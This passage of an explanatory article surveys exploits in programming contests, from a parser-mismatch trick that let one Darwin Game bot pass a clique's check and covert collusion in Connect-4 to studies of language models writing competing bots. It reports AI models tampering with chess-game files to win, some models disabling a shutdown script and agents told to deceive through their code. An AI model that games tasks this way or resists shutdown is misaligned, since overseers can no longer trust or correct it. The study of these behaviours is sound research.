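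Multicore's program protected itself by simulating only very simple opponents. Every entry had to define two functions, and each definition needs an opening parenthesis. Multicore reasoned that code with no more than two opening parentheses could not be calling any other function. Multicore suspected that someone could get around this filter, but told nobody about it before the deadline. A program called RaterBot avoided the danger altogether by never running its opponent's code. Instead, it counted the 2s and 3s in the code to estimate how aggressive the opponent was.

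### A bot that passed for an ally

The most important use of source code in the tournament was cooperative. A clique had dominated an earlier version of the game, described in 2017, until members who betrayed the clique beat everyone else. An entrant called Vanilla_cabs saw that bots could now check each other's code for betrayal. Ten players agreed to submit clones that would share most of their code and cooperate with each other until round 90, by which time they hoped to have eliminated everyone else. Each clone could then run any custom code its author had added. To avoid wasting turns, the clones compared their custom code to decide who would play 3 first.

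Eight of the ten followed through and one dropped out. The tenth was Multicore, who had joined in order to cheat the recognition check.

The check split the opponent's code into lines and compared the shared part with the clone's own. After more than eight hours of work, including reading Python's source code, Multicore found a rare character that the check treated as the end of a line but the Python interpreter did not. With this character separating its lines, a copy of the shared code passed the check, but the interpreter skipped it as one long comment and ran Multicore's own code instead. The bot could then cooperate perfectly with the clones while exploiting the silly bots and staying friendly with outsiders whom the clones would soon start to take advantage of.

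Security engineers will recognise this kind of flaw, in which one component inspects a piece of data, another acts on it, and the two read it differently. Vanilla_cabs had taken reasonable precautions, keeping the code secret from outsiders and leaving in an obvious hole to see who would report it. Only one member did, and Vanilla_cabs did not trust that member, who had earlier asked for changes that would make the clones easier to simulate. Another member had suggested making everyone fit their custom code on one line, which might have prevented the mismatch, but Vanilla_cabs had worried that some people would then submit broken bots.

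Multicore's bot passed the clique's official checking tool, but it is unclear how much the bypass helped it in the tournament. In lsusr's first report, the bot did slightly better than the average clone after ten rounds, but lsusr later marked those results as wrong. Taleuntum ran a private simulation with eight bots for 160 rounds, and Multicore's bot and two clones ended with roughly equal shares. That suggests the bypass was enough for the bot to survive among the clones but not to overtake them, although one run with eight bots is very weak evidence about a tournament with 54.

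People designed all of these attacks, knowing what they were attacking and why the attack should work, whereas evolution found the tic-tac-toe crash. Training would have struggled to find the attacks in the Darwin Game, because an agent that can only choose numbers from 0 to 5 cannot tamper with its opponent's code. Even if the agent could write code, Multicore's trick earned nothing until every line was right, so selection would have had no partial successes to build on.

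### Keeping programs apart

The obvious defence is to run each entry in its own process, or in a container, which also restricts the files and network connections it can reach. Battlecode, an annual MIT contest where entrants program armies of simulated robots, goes further than most. Under its 2026 rules, each robot runs in its own Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs, so even robots on the same team cannot share variables. CodeClash and LLM Skirmish, two recent contests for bots written by language models, also isolate their entries.

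Separating the bots stops one from calling, reading or rewriting another, which prevents every exploit described in the rock-paper-scissors talk. It would not have protected AbstractSpyTreeBot, which copied the hostile code into its own process. A bot that simulates its opponent needs a second sandbox for the opponent's code. Alternatively, the organiser can offer a service that runs the opponent somewhere safe and returns only its move.

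Running each bot as a separate program slows a tournament down. An organiser writing for the careers site Dice ran a contest with 16 bots, each a separate executable, and a round of four games took almost two minutes. Over several weeks, he completed 570 rounds, which gave each bot 570 games. The winner won 28.42% of its games, while an average bot would win 25% of four-player games. Over 570 games the standard error is nearly two percentage points, so the winner's lead was less than two standard errors. If all the bots had run inside one program, he could probably have played many more games and ranked the bots more reliably.

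An organiser can also restrict which parts of the programming language entrants may use. Battlecode allows only listed libraries and forbids certain functions, including ones that look up code by name, coordinate parallel threads or open files. A robot that breaks these rules "explodes" during the match, even if its code compiled without errors. These restrictions remove the tools that most tampering depends on, and they work even when bots share a process. Multicore's limit on parentheses was a crude version of the same idea, applied by a player instead of an organiser.

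But someone has to maintain the list, one harmless-looking function can make it ineffective, and entrants lose useful tools. lsusr instead allowed standard libraries such as the numerical package numpy, which made the tournament more pleasant to enter but much harder to secure.

### Limits on time, memory and instructions

Time and memory limits stop a program from using up the computer that everyone shares. Battlecode allows a robot about 8 megabytes of working memory and warns that a robot that uses more may explode. Such a limit does not protect a program from its own reaction to an opponent's move, and it would have made the tic-tac-toe attack easier. At one byte per cell, 8 megabytes holds a square board about 2,800 cells wide, so a mark 3,000 cells away in both directions would have been enough to crash a program that stored the full grid.

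Time limits have a similar weakness, as the stalling bots in the 2013 prisoner's dilemma contest showed. They also penalize honest programs. In one tournament for StarCraft bots, BananaBrain, the entry with the second-highest win rate, exceeded the time limit per frame in 97 of its 1,350 games. If each overrun made it lose the game, overruns account for more than a third of its 274 losses. They may have happened without any interference from opponents.

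Measured time also varies slightly from run to run, depending on what else the computer is doing, so Battlecode counts instructions instead. Java code compiles to steps called bytecodes, roughly one for each basic operation such as a subtraction, and most robots may execute 17,500 of them per turn. The same program given the same inputs always uses the same number of bytecodes. Re-running a match between the same bots therefore gives exactly the same result, which helps people find out why a robot froze.

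*Java bytecode hacking for fun and profit* (2014), by a former contestant, explains how the count works. Before a match, the tournament software divides each program into blocks of instructions that always run together, calculates how much each block counts toward the limit, and inserts a checkpoint at the end of the block. During the match, each checkpoint adds its block's amount to a running total. When the total passes the limit, the software halts that robot and moves on to the next one. An earlier version of Battlecode checked every instruction separately on a custom virtual machine, which was much slower.

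Counting bytecodes stops a bot from gaining by hogging the processor, and it doesn't depend on how fast the tournament computer is. However, the organiser has to build and maintain special software, and entrants can optimise for the count, which only approximates real computation. At the time of the 2014 article, a complicated instruction counted the same as a trivial one, so the article recommended using complicated ones wherever possible. In one example, rearranging a loop reduced it from ten bytecodes per pass to seven without changing what it did.

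In 2012, Battlecode refunded unused bytecodes as energy for the robots. The author's team wrote a "hibernation" mode that used 69 bytecodes a turn, where a typical robot used between 1,000 and 2,000, so the team could support about twice as many robots as normal. This was legal and rather clever, and it turned the refund rule into a large military advantage.

The organisers have since had to correct how Battlecode counts bytecodes. Creating a list of 1,000 items takes a single bytecode, so the 2026 rules add to the count for every item. Python entries, newly allowed to play against Java ones, have their raw count multiplied by three, a conversion that the organisers admit is imperfect. In rare cases, "very advanced usages" of Java still run extremely slowly within the bytecode limit, so each team also has a limit on total running time and loses if it exceeds it.

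### Checking moves and results

The tournament software should also check every move before acting on it. In the Darwin Game, a bot had to return a whole number from 0 to 5. In Battlecode, a robot that tries to walk onto an occupied square gets an error message and stays where it is. Checks like these stop a bot from winning with an illegal move or passing damaging data to its rival disguised as a move. They require the organiser to program the rules exactly, including all the odd cases. They do not protect against a distant mark in tic-tac-toe or an unusual bet in poker, since those moves are legal.

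Results also need checking when the organiser does not run the matches. In the game Robocode, people program simulated tanks, and volunteers run one league's matches on their own computers. A participant in a discussion on RoboWiki's *Talk:Darkcanuck/RRServer* recalls that someone accidentally ran one-on-one matches with a setting meant for group battles. This produced scores of 20,000 to 16,000 and damaged the league's ratings "beyond repair". He had never seen a bot legitimately score more than 8,000, so he proposed rejecting any score above that, and the person building a new server agreed. A cheat could still submit false results on purpose by keeping the scores below 8,000.

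Testing bots before the contest catches some fragile programs. The organiser of the contest on Dice admitted only bots that passed a series of tests on standard positions, and most entrants met the standard within a few days. One university course offered students extra credit for reporting exploits in its robot contest, and more if they suggested a fix. This approach depends on the credit being worth more to students than using the exploit in the contest.

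### Random seeds

A random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Billings wanted his tournament to be reproducible, so he required any entrant who supplied a generator to give it a fixed seed. But anything that makes a match repeatable may also help an opponent predict it. If the organiser chooses the seed after entries close and publishes it after the match, he can make the match repeatable without revealing the sequence in advance.

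Hiding the seed would not necessarily have stopped Nostradamus, because a program can sometimes work out the rest of a weak generator's sequence from the numbers it has already seen. The organiser therefore also needs a generator that resists this, and a separate one for each player so that no bot can draw from or disturb its opponent's generator. Stronger generators are somewhat slower, but this hardly matters when each bot needs only a few random numbers per move.

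### What a crash should cost

A program that crashed in the 1997 tic-tac-toe contest lost one match. The Darwin Game had a harsher penalty: lsusr would disqualify the entire entry and restart the game without it. This rewards an attacker even more, because a rival disappears from every later round. The penalty encourages people to write robust programs, but it also means re-running the tournament, possibly several times. One reader suggested punishing only the copy that had failed, which would have reduced both the attacker's reward and the need for re-runs.

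Battlecode penalises faults less severely. A robot that runs out of bytecodes pauses and continues from the same point on its next turn. An error uses up 500 bytecodes, about 3% of a robot's allowance, although an unhandled error may paralyse the robot. An opponent that triggers a fault may therefore gain a turn or disable one robot, which is much less than winning the match. The drawback of pausing is that a robot can resume with outdated information. In the rules' example, a robot checks that a square is empty, loses the rest of its turn and then tries to move there after another robot has taken the square.

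If the organiser replays crashed games instead, a program can be written to crash when it is about to lose. The organiser would have to know who was responsible for the crash, and in cases like the tic-tac-toe crashes that is a matter of opinion.

### Collusion through legal moves

Isolation cannot stop programs from communicating through the game itself. In 2002 the Cambridge University Computing Society held an online contest for programs that play Connect-4, in which players drop tokens into a grid and try to line up four. Murdoch, Zieliński and a colleague won it with 30 programs, most of which lost on purpose (Murdoch and Zieliński, 2004, *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games*).

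The organisers had changed the rules to let players pass, hoping to defeat the standard strategies. They did not foresee that this would leave nobody able to force a win. Murdoch and Zieliński found a simple way to guarantee at least a draw. They divided much of the board into pairs of squares, chosen so that an opponent who never got both squares of a pair could not complete a line of four. Whenever the opponent placed a token in one square of a pair, their programs took the other.

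A program that always draws cannot win a league, where a match was worth two points to the winner and a draw was worth one to each side. It can win if other programs lose to it deliberately. The paper calls the intended winners Foxes and the programs that lose to them Chickens. Suppose there are c Chickens. A Fox gets two points from each of them, whereas a perfect independent program gets only one, because the Chickens play it for a draw. The Fox therefore finishes c points ahead. Weak independent programs reduce this lead, since a perfect program beats them and a Fox, which plays only to draw, does not. With r of these weak programs, which the paper calls Rabbits,

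Fox's lead over a perfect player = c − r.

So the group needed more Chickens than there were Rabbits, no matter how many good players entered. The top five in the league went on to a knockout stage, where collusion helps much less, so the group wanted all five places. They added an intermediate type, the Rooster, which beat Chickens and lost to Foxes. The contest allowed ten entries per person, and the three members entered two Foxes, four Roosters and 24 Chickens.

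The programs had to recognise each other, but each received only the number of its opponent's move. The rules forbade outside contact, to stop programs from consulting a person or a faster computer, but did not forbid collusion between opponents. Murdoch and Zieliński considered signalling through how long each move took. However, the organisers planned to show the final stage live, and delays could have scrambled the signal.

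The colluding programs recognised each other by their choices between equally good moves. Connect-4 often offers several moves that lead to the same outcome, and a secret number shared by the programs determined which one they played. If an opponent had made every expected choice by the tenth move, the program treated it as an accomplice. By then the game could have followed at least 960 different sequences, so an independent program that used the same strategy but chose at random between equally good moves would be mistaken for an accomplice in at most one game in 960. A program that had recognised a superior then passed on every turn until it lost.

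The losing program did all the recognizing, so the Foxes contained no code for it. Anyone who suspected the Foxes of cheating would have found no evidence of it in their source code.

The results matched the theory closely. Each program's record lists 84 matches, two against each of the 42 others. Each Fox won 58, drew 26 and lost none, for 142 points. Deliberate losses by 28 Chickens and Roosters would account for 56 of those wins. The best independent program had 99 points. With about six Rabbits, the formula predicts that a Fox would lead that program by 2 × (28 − 6) = 44 points, and the actual lead was 43. Roosters took the other three places in the knockout stage, and the lowest of them had 129 points, 30 more than the best independent program.

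The weakness here was in the league, which let one player's result depend on how hard other players tried. No opponent's program had a fault, so this was not an implementation exploit, and replacing the independent programs with perfect ones would not have helped.

Billings had anticipated something like this in his rock-paper-scissors contest. He allowed several entries from one person only if they were independent, and reserved the right to count a match between them as a tie if one seemed to be losing on purpose. That rule would not have been enough at Cambridge, because it covered only entries by the same person. Each Fox would still have faced 20 entries from the group's other two members, and at least 19 of them would have lost to it, far more than the six Rabbits.

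Organisers can also look for collusion afterwards. Murdoch and Zieliński suggest looking for players who are exceptionally unlucky or whose skill changes suddenly during a game, but note that colluders who expect these checks can disguise the signs. StarCraft tournaments publish bots' source code and recordings of their games, and one tournament disqualified a bot called BigEyes after its author could not produce the code. In the Connect-4 contest, source code would have exposed the Chickens if someone had read the losing programs.

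The last option is to change the scoring. Murdoch and Zieliński tried a method borrowed from elections, in which the organiser repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring players along with all the points that others won from them. When they applied it to the real results, it eliminated every Chicken but left the Foxes and all the good independent programs. These draw against each other, so the contest would still have had no clear winner.

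## Language models that compete through code

People designed the attacks in the Darwin Game, but language models can now write such code. Many of them work as agents with a shell, a text interface for running commands and editing files. An agent can try to win a game by playing better or by writing a better bot. If the shell gives it access, it can also change the opponent's program or the file that records the game.

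### Chess with the game's files in reach

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. The models had no realistic chance of winning by playing chess. But each model had a shell, where it ran a script to make its moves and could also reach the files that ran the game.

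Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before acting, often hacked the game without any hint that normal play would fail, as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. A reasoning model can work out for itself that it will lose to Stockfish, a strong chess engine, which may put it in much the same position as a model that has been told. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are less prone to hacking when they expect to lose.

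Rewriting the stored position would beat any engine, however well built, and swapping the engine for a weaker one would work against any program kept in the same unprotected place. By the substitution test, the fault was in the environment and not in Stockfish. The study is still relevant here because it tests whether a losing model will tamper with the software around the game instead of trying to win by playing.

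Critics objected that the researchers had effectively invited this behavior. The prompt told the models to win, rather than to play chess, and suggested that they look around. Standing instructions also told them to consider alternative approaches whenever they planned. A person given those instructions and a hopeless game might well conclude that the puzzle was to find another way to win. However, the standing instructions also recommended trying straightforward approaches first, and the prompt specified how to submit moves.

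The researchers had been open about the wording, stating in the first sentence of their abstract that they instructed the models to win. Defenders of the study added that it was about ambiguous instructions. Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a goal but not its purpose, which can only happen when the wording leaves room for it. People give coding agents equally loose instructions, such as to keep going until the tests pass. This is a good defense if the claim is only that some models will tamper with a game when nobody has set limits. It does not support the stronger claim that models cheat when they know they shouldn't, because the prompt never forbade tampering.

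The wording of a prompt can strongly affect how models behave in such experiments. In another Palisade study, some models disabled a script that was about to shut them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that this behaviour disappeared once the prompt said that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others. Palisade tried the same sentence on more models, and not all of them stopped disabling the script. One of its researchers later wrote that such behaviour can be shown to exist, but nobody yet knows how to go on to explain when and why it occurs.

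### Giving the model a fair way to win

In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, Gerson and Aditya tried to find out why models do this. They adapted Palisade's environment for GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, and added a simpler game, four-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or a loss lost 1 point. The most important change let a model buy a hint that gave the best move, at a price the researchers varied. Before the official game, each model was to read the script that ran the game and play a practice game against the strong opponent. This gave the models similar knowledge of what they could tamper with and how likely they were to lose.

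The researchers recorded whether a model first bought a hint or first tried to cheat, and calculated

hint share = hint runs / (hint runs + cheating runs)

from 20 runs at each price. As hints became more expensive, the share fell roughly in a straight line for all three models in both games. At a price of 11 points, a win with one hint leaves the model on −1, the same as a loss, and the models almost never bought one. GPT-5 was the most willing to pay, Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to cheat, and o3 came in between. This order was not apparent in runs without hints, so counting how often models cheat in a hopeless game may be a poor way to compare them.

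A model that cared only about points and expected to get away with cheating would cheat rather than give up even one point for a hint. These models often took the hint and lost the points. They may have been reluctant to cheat, or they may have doubted that it would work, and varying the penalty for a hint cannot by itself distinguish these explanations. The behavior of less capable models was harder to interpret. o3-mini and two versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of downloadable models, often took a hint even when the penalty was as large as the one for losing.

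The experiment addresses part of the objection to Palisade's study, because these models had an honest way to win and sometimes cheated even when an honest win was still worthwhile. But the models were told to "set the record" and directed to the game's script, and the prompt didn't specify whether they could change files. The experiment therefore doesn't show what they would have done if the prompt had ruled out tampering.

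Gerson and Aditya also looked for the moment at which a run turned toward cheating. They took a finished run, went back to a particular action, and let the model continue afresh many times, once with that action in its history and once without it. The effect of action *i* is

E[hint share | actions up to i] − E[hint share | actions up to i − 1].

One decisive action for o3 was trying to read the opponent's source code. The researchers had compiled the code, so o3 got only an error message, but it still became more likely to cheat afterwards. In another run, o3 went straight to the practice game instead, and the hint share rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8. These estimates are rough because they come from four runs with only 20 continuations at each point. With 20 continuations, a share of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11. GPT-5 did not show the effect.

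Models also cheated more after trying and failing at the hard task. Telling them in the system prompt that the task was hard did not always have the same effect. Palisade's nudge to the non-reasoning models may therefore have encouraged cheating less than a few lost games would have, although nobody has tested this on those models.

### Programs that may read each other

The rules of an open-source game allow players to look at each other's code, which can help both of them. For example, in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both score 3. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects,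 and the player who switched gets at most 1.

This is a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player can do better by replacing only their own. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so open code makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The identical-code rule is brittle, because two programs that both follow it will defect against each other if they differ by a single space. A looser comparison can let in an impostor, as it did in the Darwin Game. Theorists have therefore studied programs that cooperate if they can prove certain things about the opponent's code.

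Language models can only play such games well if they understand the programs they read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this understanding on 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88% of the strategies with comments and class names removed, and about 84% with all the names in the code replaced by meaningless ones. That accuracy is impressive, but no opponent had disguised these programs to fool the model.

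The researchers then had agents, all based on Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each pairing played ten contests of ten stages. In each stage, an agent wrote a plan in English and turned it into Python. From the second stage on, it first saw its opponent's previous program and the history of play. The programs played either ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for any coin, but the opponent loses two if the coin is the opponent's colour.

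The three types of agent differed only in their instructions. Payoff maximisers were told to get the highest score they could and defend it. Cooperative agents were told to do the same without deceiving or harming the opponent. Deceptive agents were allowed to mislead the opponent when this helped, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

A second model, GPT-4o, judged what each program was trying to do. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents the most. Payoff maximisers mixed exploitation with defence, while cooperative agents mostly defended themselves and rarely attempted exploitation. Only the deceptive agents regularly used feints.

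An "exploitation attempt" was any attempt to take advantage of a perceived weakness in the opponent's last program, so these counts include ordinary best responses to a player who is too generous. The judge also read each agent's private plan, and the instructions told deceptive agents to describe their deceptions there. The differences between the types therefore partly show that Kimi K2 followed its instructions.

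Deception earned very little, even against cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate number of points to the deceptive agents and the payoff maximisers. The programs analysed each other's code far less after the first stage, as the agents came to rely on the history of play. This may partly explain the result, because misleading code cannot fool a program that looks only at moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

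To see which type would last, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average scores into a standard model of evolution. If type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population and A is the table of scores between types, the share changes at the rate

xᵢ × [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

The first term in the brackets is the type's average score and the second is the population's, so any type that scores above the population average becomes more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. Deception could therefore persist even if it gives only a small advantage in individual matches.

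### Tournaments between bots that models write

A model that cannot reach its opponent's files has to improve its own program. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) ran 1,680 tournaments of this kind among eight models in six games, including poker, a tank battle and Core War. Each tournament matched two models over 15 rounds. In each round, both models had up to 30 turns to edit their code. Their programs then played each other, usually in 1,000 simulated games, and each model received the logs. The models kept no memory between rounds except what they had written into their own files.

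Before the games in each round began, the tournament software checked that each model's program was valid, for example that it compiled and contained the required function. If only one program passed, its model won the round, and if neither did, the round was a tie. The paper does not report how many rounds ended this way, so its win rates do not separate better strategy from fewer invalid programs. But a model could not make its opponent fail the check, because the check came before the programs played each other.

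Each model edited its code in its own container, which included a practice copy of the game. Changing that copy should not have helped the model, since the official games ran in another container. The competing programs were less isolated during those games, because the tournament software copied them all into the same container. Some models modified their logs, but these were only copies of results the tournament had already recorded. Yang and colleagues report no case of an entrant tampering with a rival, but they don't describe looking for one. The absence of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence about what the models would do in a setting like Palisade's, where tampering was easy and effective.

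The models were also bad at working out why they had lost, a skill needed to find an opponent's weaknesses. Except for the two Claude Sonnet models, they made changes unsupported by logs or tests in more than 65% of rounds. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which won the most tournaments, gave unsupported explanations for its losses in over 17% of rounds. It tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about one in five.

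After losing one round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next less than a third of the time, compared with 71% overall. Yang and colleagues take this as a failure to adapt. Some of the drop would occur anyway, since a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. But after five losses in a row, it won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model won less than 10% of the time, so the models clearly rarely recovered against an opponent that kept beating them. Newer models have since overtaken these and may be much better at reading logs.

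### When the opponent's code is visible

Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model got a read-only copy of its opponent's code from the previous round. Each pairing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played ten tournaments.

| Model | Rounds in which it opened the opponent's code | Rounds won | Change from hidden code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
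| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

GPT-5 read its opponents' code least often, won most, and was the only model whose results improved. The experiment is too small to show that reading the code was useless, because rounds in the same tournament tend to go the same way and each model played only 20 tournaments. If every tournament had been completely one-sided, the standard error of GPT-5's win rate would have been nearly ten points, which is more than its improvement. GPT-5 also opened the code about twice per tournament on average, and it could have kept notes on what it found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the code almost every time, but its results did not measurably improve.

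The paper's main text says this test used Core War, but the appendix says Halite, a game about capturing territory. Halite fits the results much better. In the ordinary Core War tournaments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 442 points above GPT-5 on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, but in Halite GPT-5 was 114 points ahead. If the test did use Halite, the visible code controlled a bot that moved pieces around a map, and a model would mostly have used that code to predict the bot's strategy.

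LLM Skirmish (2026) is a similar contest with somewhat newer models. Each model works in its own container to write a script for a real-time strategy game, and the scripts then play each other. A model whose script fails validation sees the error and has up to three attempts to fix it, so fewer matches should be decided by broken code than in CodeClash. Each model played 100 matches. Claude Opus 4.5 won 85%, GPT 5.2 won 68%, and none of the other three models won more than 39%.

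The organisers also made every script from every round play every other script, 7,750 matches in total. This helps distinguish scripts that have improved from those that have only adapted to their last few opponents. Four of the five models got better by this measure between the first round and the fifth, with Claude Opus 4.5 gaining 20 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro got much worse, with its first scripts winning 70% of their matches and its later ones 15%. It had loaded more of the previous results into its context than the other models, and the organisers suspect this hurt its performance. They report no attacks on rival scripts, but the contest did not test for them.

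### Attacks that the rules allow

In Core War, attacking the opponent's program is clearly allowed, because the aim is to destroy it. The programs, called warriors, share a circular memory that typically has 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. A simulator runs the warriors in turns. On each turn, a warrior executes one instruction and normally moves on to the next cell. Nothing separates code from data, so a warrior can write into any cell, including those that hold its opponent's code. A process dies if it tries to execute an illegal instruction, and a warrior loses when it has no processes left.

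One of the simplest warriors, Dwarf, has only four instructions. It works its way around the whole memory, writing an illegal instruction into every fourth cell. Because Dwarf is four cells long, these instructions land at the same position in each group of four and never hit the cells it executes. More advanced warriors start extra processes so one hit does not kill them.

A language model can adapt well to a sequence of fixed opponents in this game and still lose badly to rivals that are rewriting their own code. Yang and colleagues had models climb a ladder of 264 human-written warriors, from the weakest to the strongest, adjusting their own warrior over seven rounds against each opponent. GPT-5 mini got furthest, beating the warrior ranked 260th from the bottom, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped at 205th. These scores are the best of five attempts, which adds some luck, but the gap is large.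 When the models played each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished far ahead of the rest and GPT-5 mini came last.

### Evolving warriors against their predecessors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War to study what happens when every new program has to beat the old ones. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified these programs, called warriors, but did not choose between attacking and playing fair. An evolutionary algorithm selected which warriors to keep.

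The process starts with one warrior, w₀. In round t, the algorithm searches for

wₜ = the w that maximises the expected fitness of w against w₀, …, wₜ₋₁.

All the warriors fight in the same memory. At every time step, the survivors share a fixed amount of fitness equally, so a warrior gains by staying alive and by killing others early. With two warriors, each scores 1 if both survive to the end. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. A warrior defeats another if it scores higher in a one-on-one battle.

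Within a round, the algorithm sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use, with one warrior per cell. It repeatedly picks a warrior and asks the language model to modify it. If the new version beats the warrior in its cell, it replaces it. This preserves odd designs that are not yet strong but may lead to something better. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors into a single cell, the results were clearly worse.

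The first experiment ran one round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors, so each round searched for a best response to a single fixed opponent. Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of the human warriors on average. After evolution, 89.1% of the human warriors lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But an individual evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors on average.

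The gap between 96.3% and 27.9% arises partly because the higher figure counted an opponent as beaten if any evolved warrior beat it, and partly because a warrior that had learned to destroy one opponent usually failed against others, as an implementation exploit would. In Core War, however, exploiting an opponent's program is hard to separate from playing well. The opponent's layout in memory is both its strategy and its implementation, so a warrior that always bombs the right cells is doing both.

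Kumar and colleagues then ran the full process from 96 different starting warriors and tested the results one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors that had not been used in the evolution. The average share of these human-written warriors that a new warrior could beat or tie rose over the rounds, even when each warrior trained against only the previous champion. A changing opponent was therefore enough to make the warriors' play more general. One particularly good warrior beat 80.1% of the human-written ones and beat or tied 84.5%.

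Warriors from different starting points also became more alike in which opponents they did well or badly against, though not in their code. The tendency was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. The strongest warriors generally started many processes, which makes sense because an attacker has to stop every one of them.

Warriors improved more consistently when they trained against more of the earlier champions. When each warrior faced only its immediate predecessor, there were many cycles in which one champion beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Training against up to ten earlier champions reduced the number of these cycles by 77%. Some cycles remained, so a warrior that beats most human designs can still lose to another warrior produced by the same process.

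## Training an attacker against a fixed neural network

An adversarial policy uses ordinary moves to steer its victim into positions that the victim's neural network misjudges. Sandboxing the programs doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't touch the victim's files, memory or clock, and the victim still has to observe its opponent's moves in order to play.

### The victim as part of the environment

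When two agents learn at the same time, each one's best move depends on what the other has just learned. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, removed this difficulty by holding the victim's policy fixed. Let s be the state of the game, a the attacker's action and b the victim's. The rules, T, give the odds of each possible next state. Because the victim always draws its action from the same policy, πᵥ, the attacker can treat that policy as one more rule:

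s′ ~ T(s, a, b), where b ~ πᵥ(s).

Only a is left to choose. The two-player game has become a Markov decision process, the standard one-agent problem in reinforcement learning, and the attacker looks for the policy that maximises

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …].

Here Rₜ is the attacker's reward at step t, and γ is a number just below 1 (0.99 in these experiments) that makes later rewards worth less. Gleave and colleagues gave a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The attacker therefore learns a best response to the victim, with some preference for winning quickly, and an off-the-shelf learning algorithm can train it.

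The attacker needs unlimited practice games against a victim that stays the same, but it doesn't need to see inside the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues argue that a fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new problems. Freezing also prevents the victim from learning from its losses.

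### Robots that won without standing up

The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, for at least 680 million time steps each. The attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3% as long. One attacker took about eight hours to train on four processor cores.

In a contest called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the time. An attacker, which is a blocker trained against that fixed runner, won 86% of the time. It never stood up, but dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out, the attacking goalkeeper also never stood up, but still did better than normal goalkeepers against most of the kickers.

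To test whether any strange behaviour would confuse these robots, Gleave and colleagues tried opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass, so the runner could cope with strange behaviour that wasn't optimised against it. The goalkeeping result is less impressive, because random and limp goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of their games.

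The most informative experiment hid the attacker from the runner. The runner's input always showed the blocker standing in a typical starting position, whatever the blocker was doing. This hurt the runner against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but the blinded runner beat the attacker 99% of the time. An attacker that won by physically getting in the way would have gained from not being seen. This is a strong version of the substitution test, because the blinded runner is a worse player in general and the attacker still had almost no chance against it.

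The attack was less effective in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses at once. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won. Gleave and colleagues had also changed the rule on falling. The victims had trained in a version where falling before any contact was a draw, so they had less reason to learn to stay upright.

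The sumo attack performed poorly with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to fool when the attacker controls more of its input, and the humanoid's joint positions take up 24 numbers, compared with 15 for the four-legged robot's. Their explanation fits what researchers have found with image classifiers. But two body types are not much evidence, and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to knock over for reasons unrelated to its inputs.

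Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A new attacker then beat the retrained runner by lying on the ground and tripping it, which is closer to blocking than the first attacker's tactic was.

### Searching with the victim's own network

These robots were the best available for their contests, but they weren't very skilled. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for the same kind of weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

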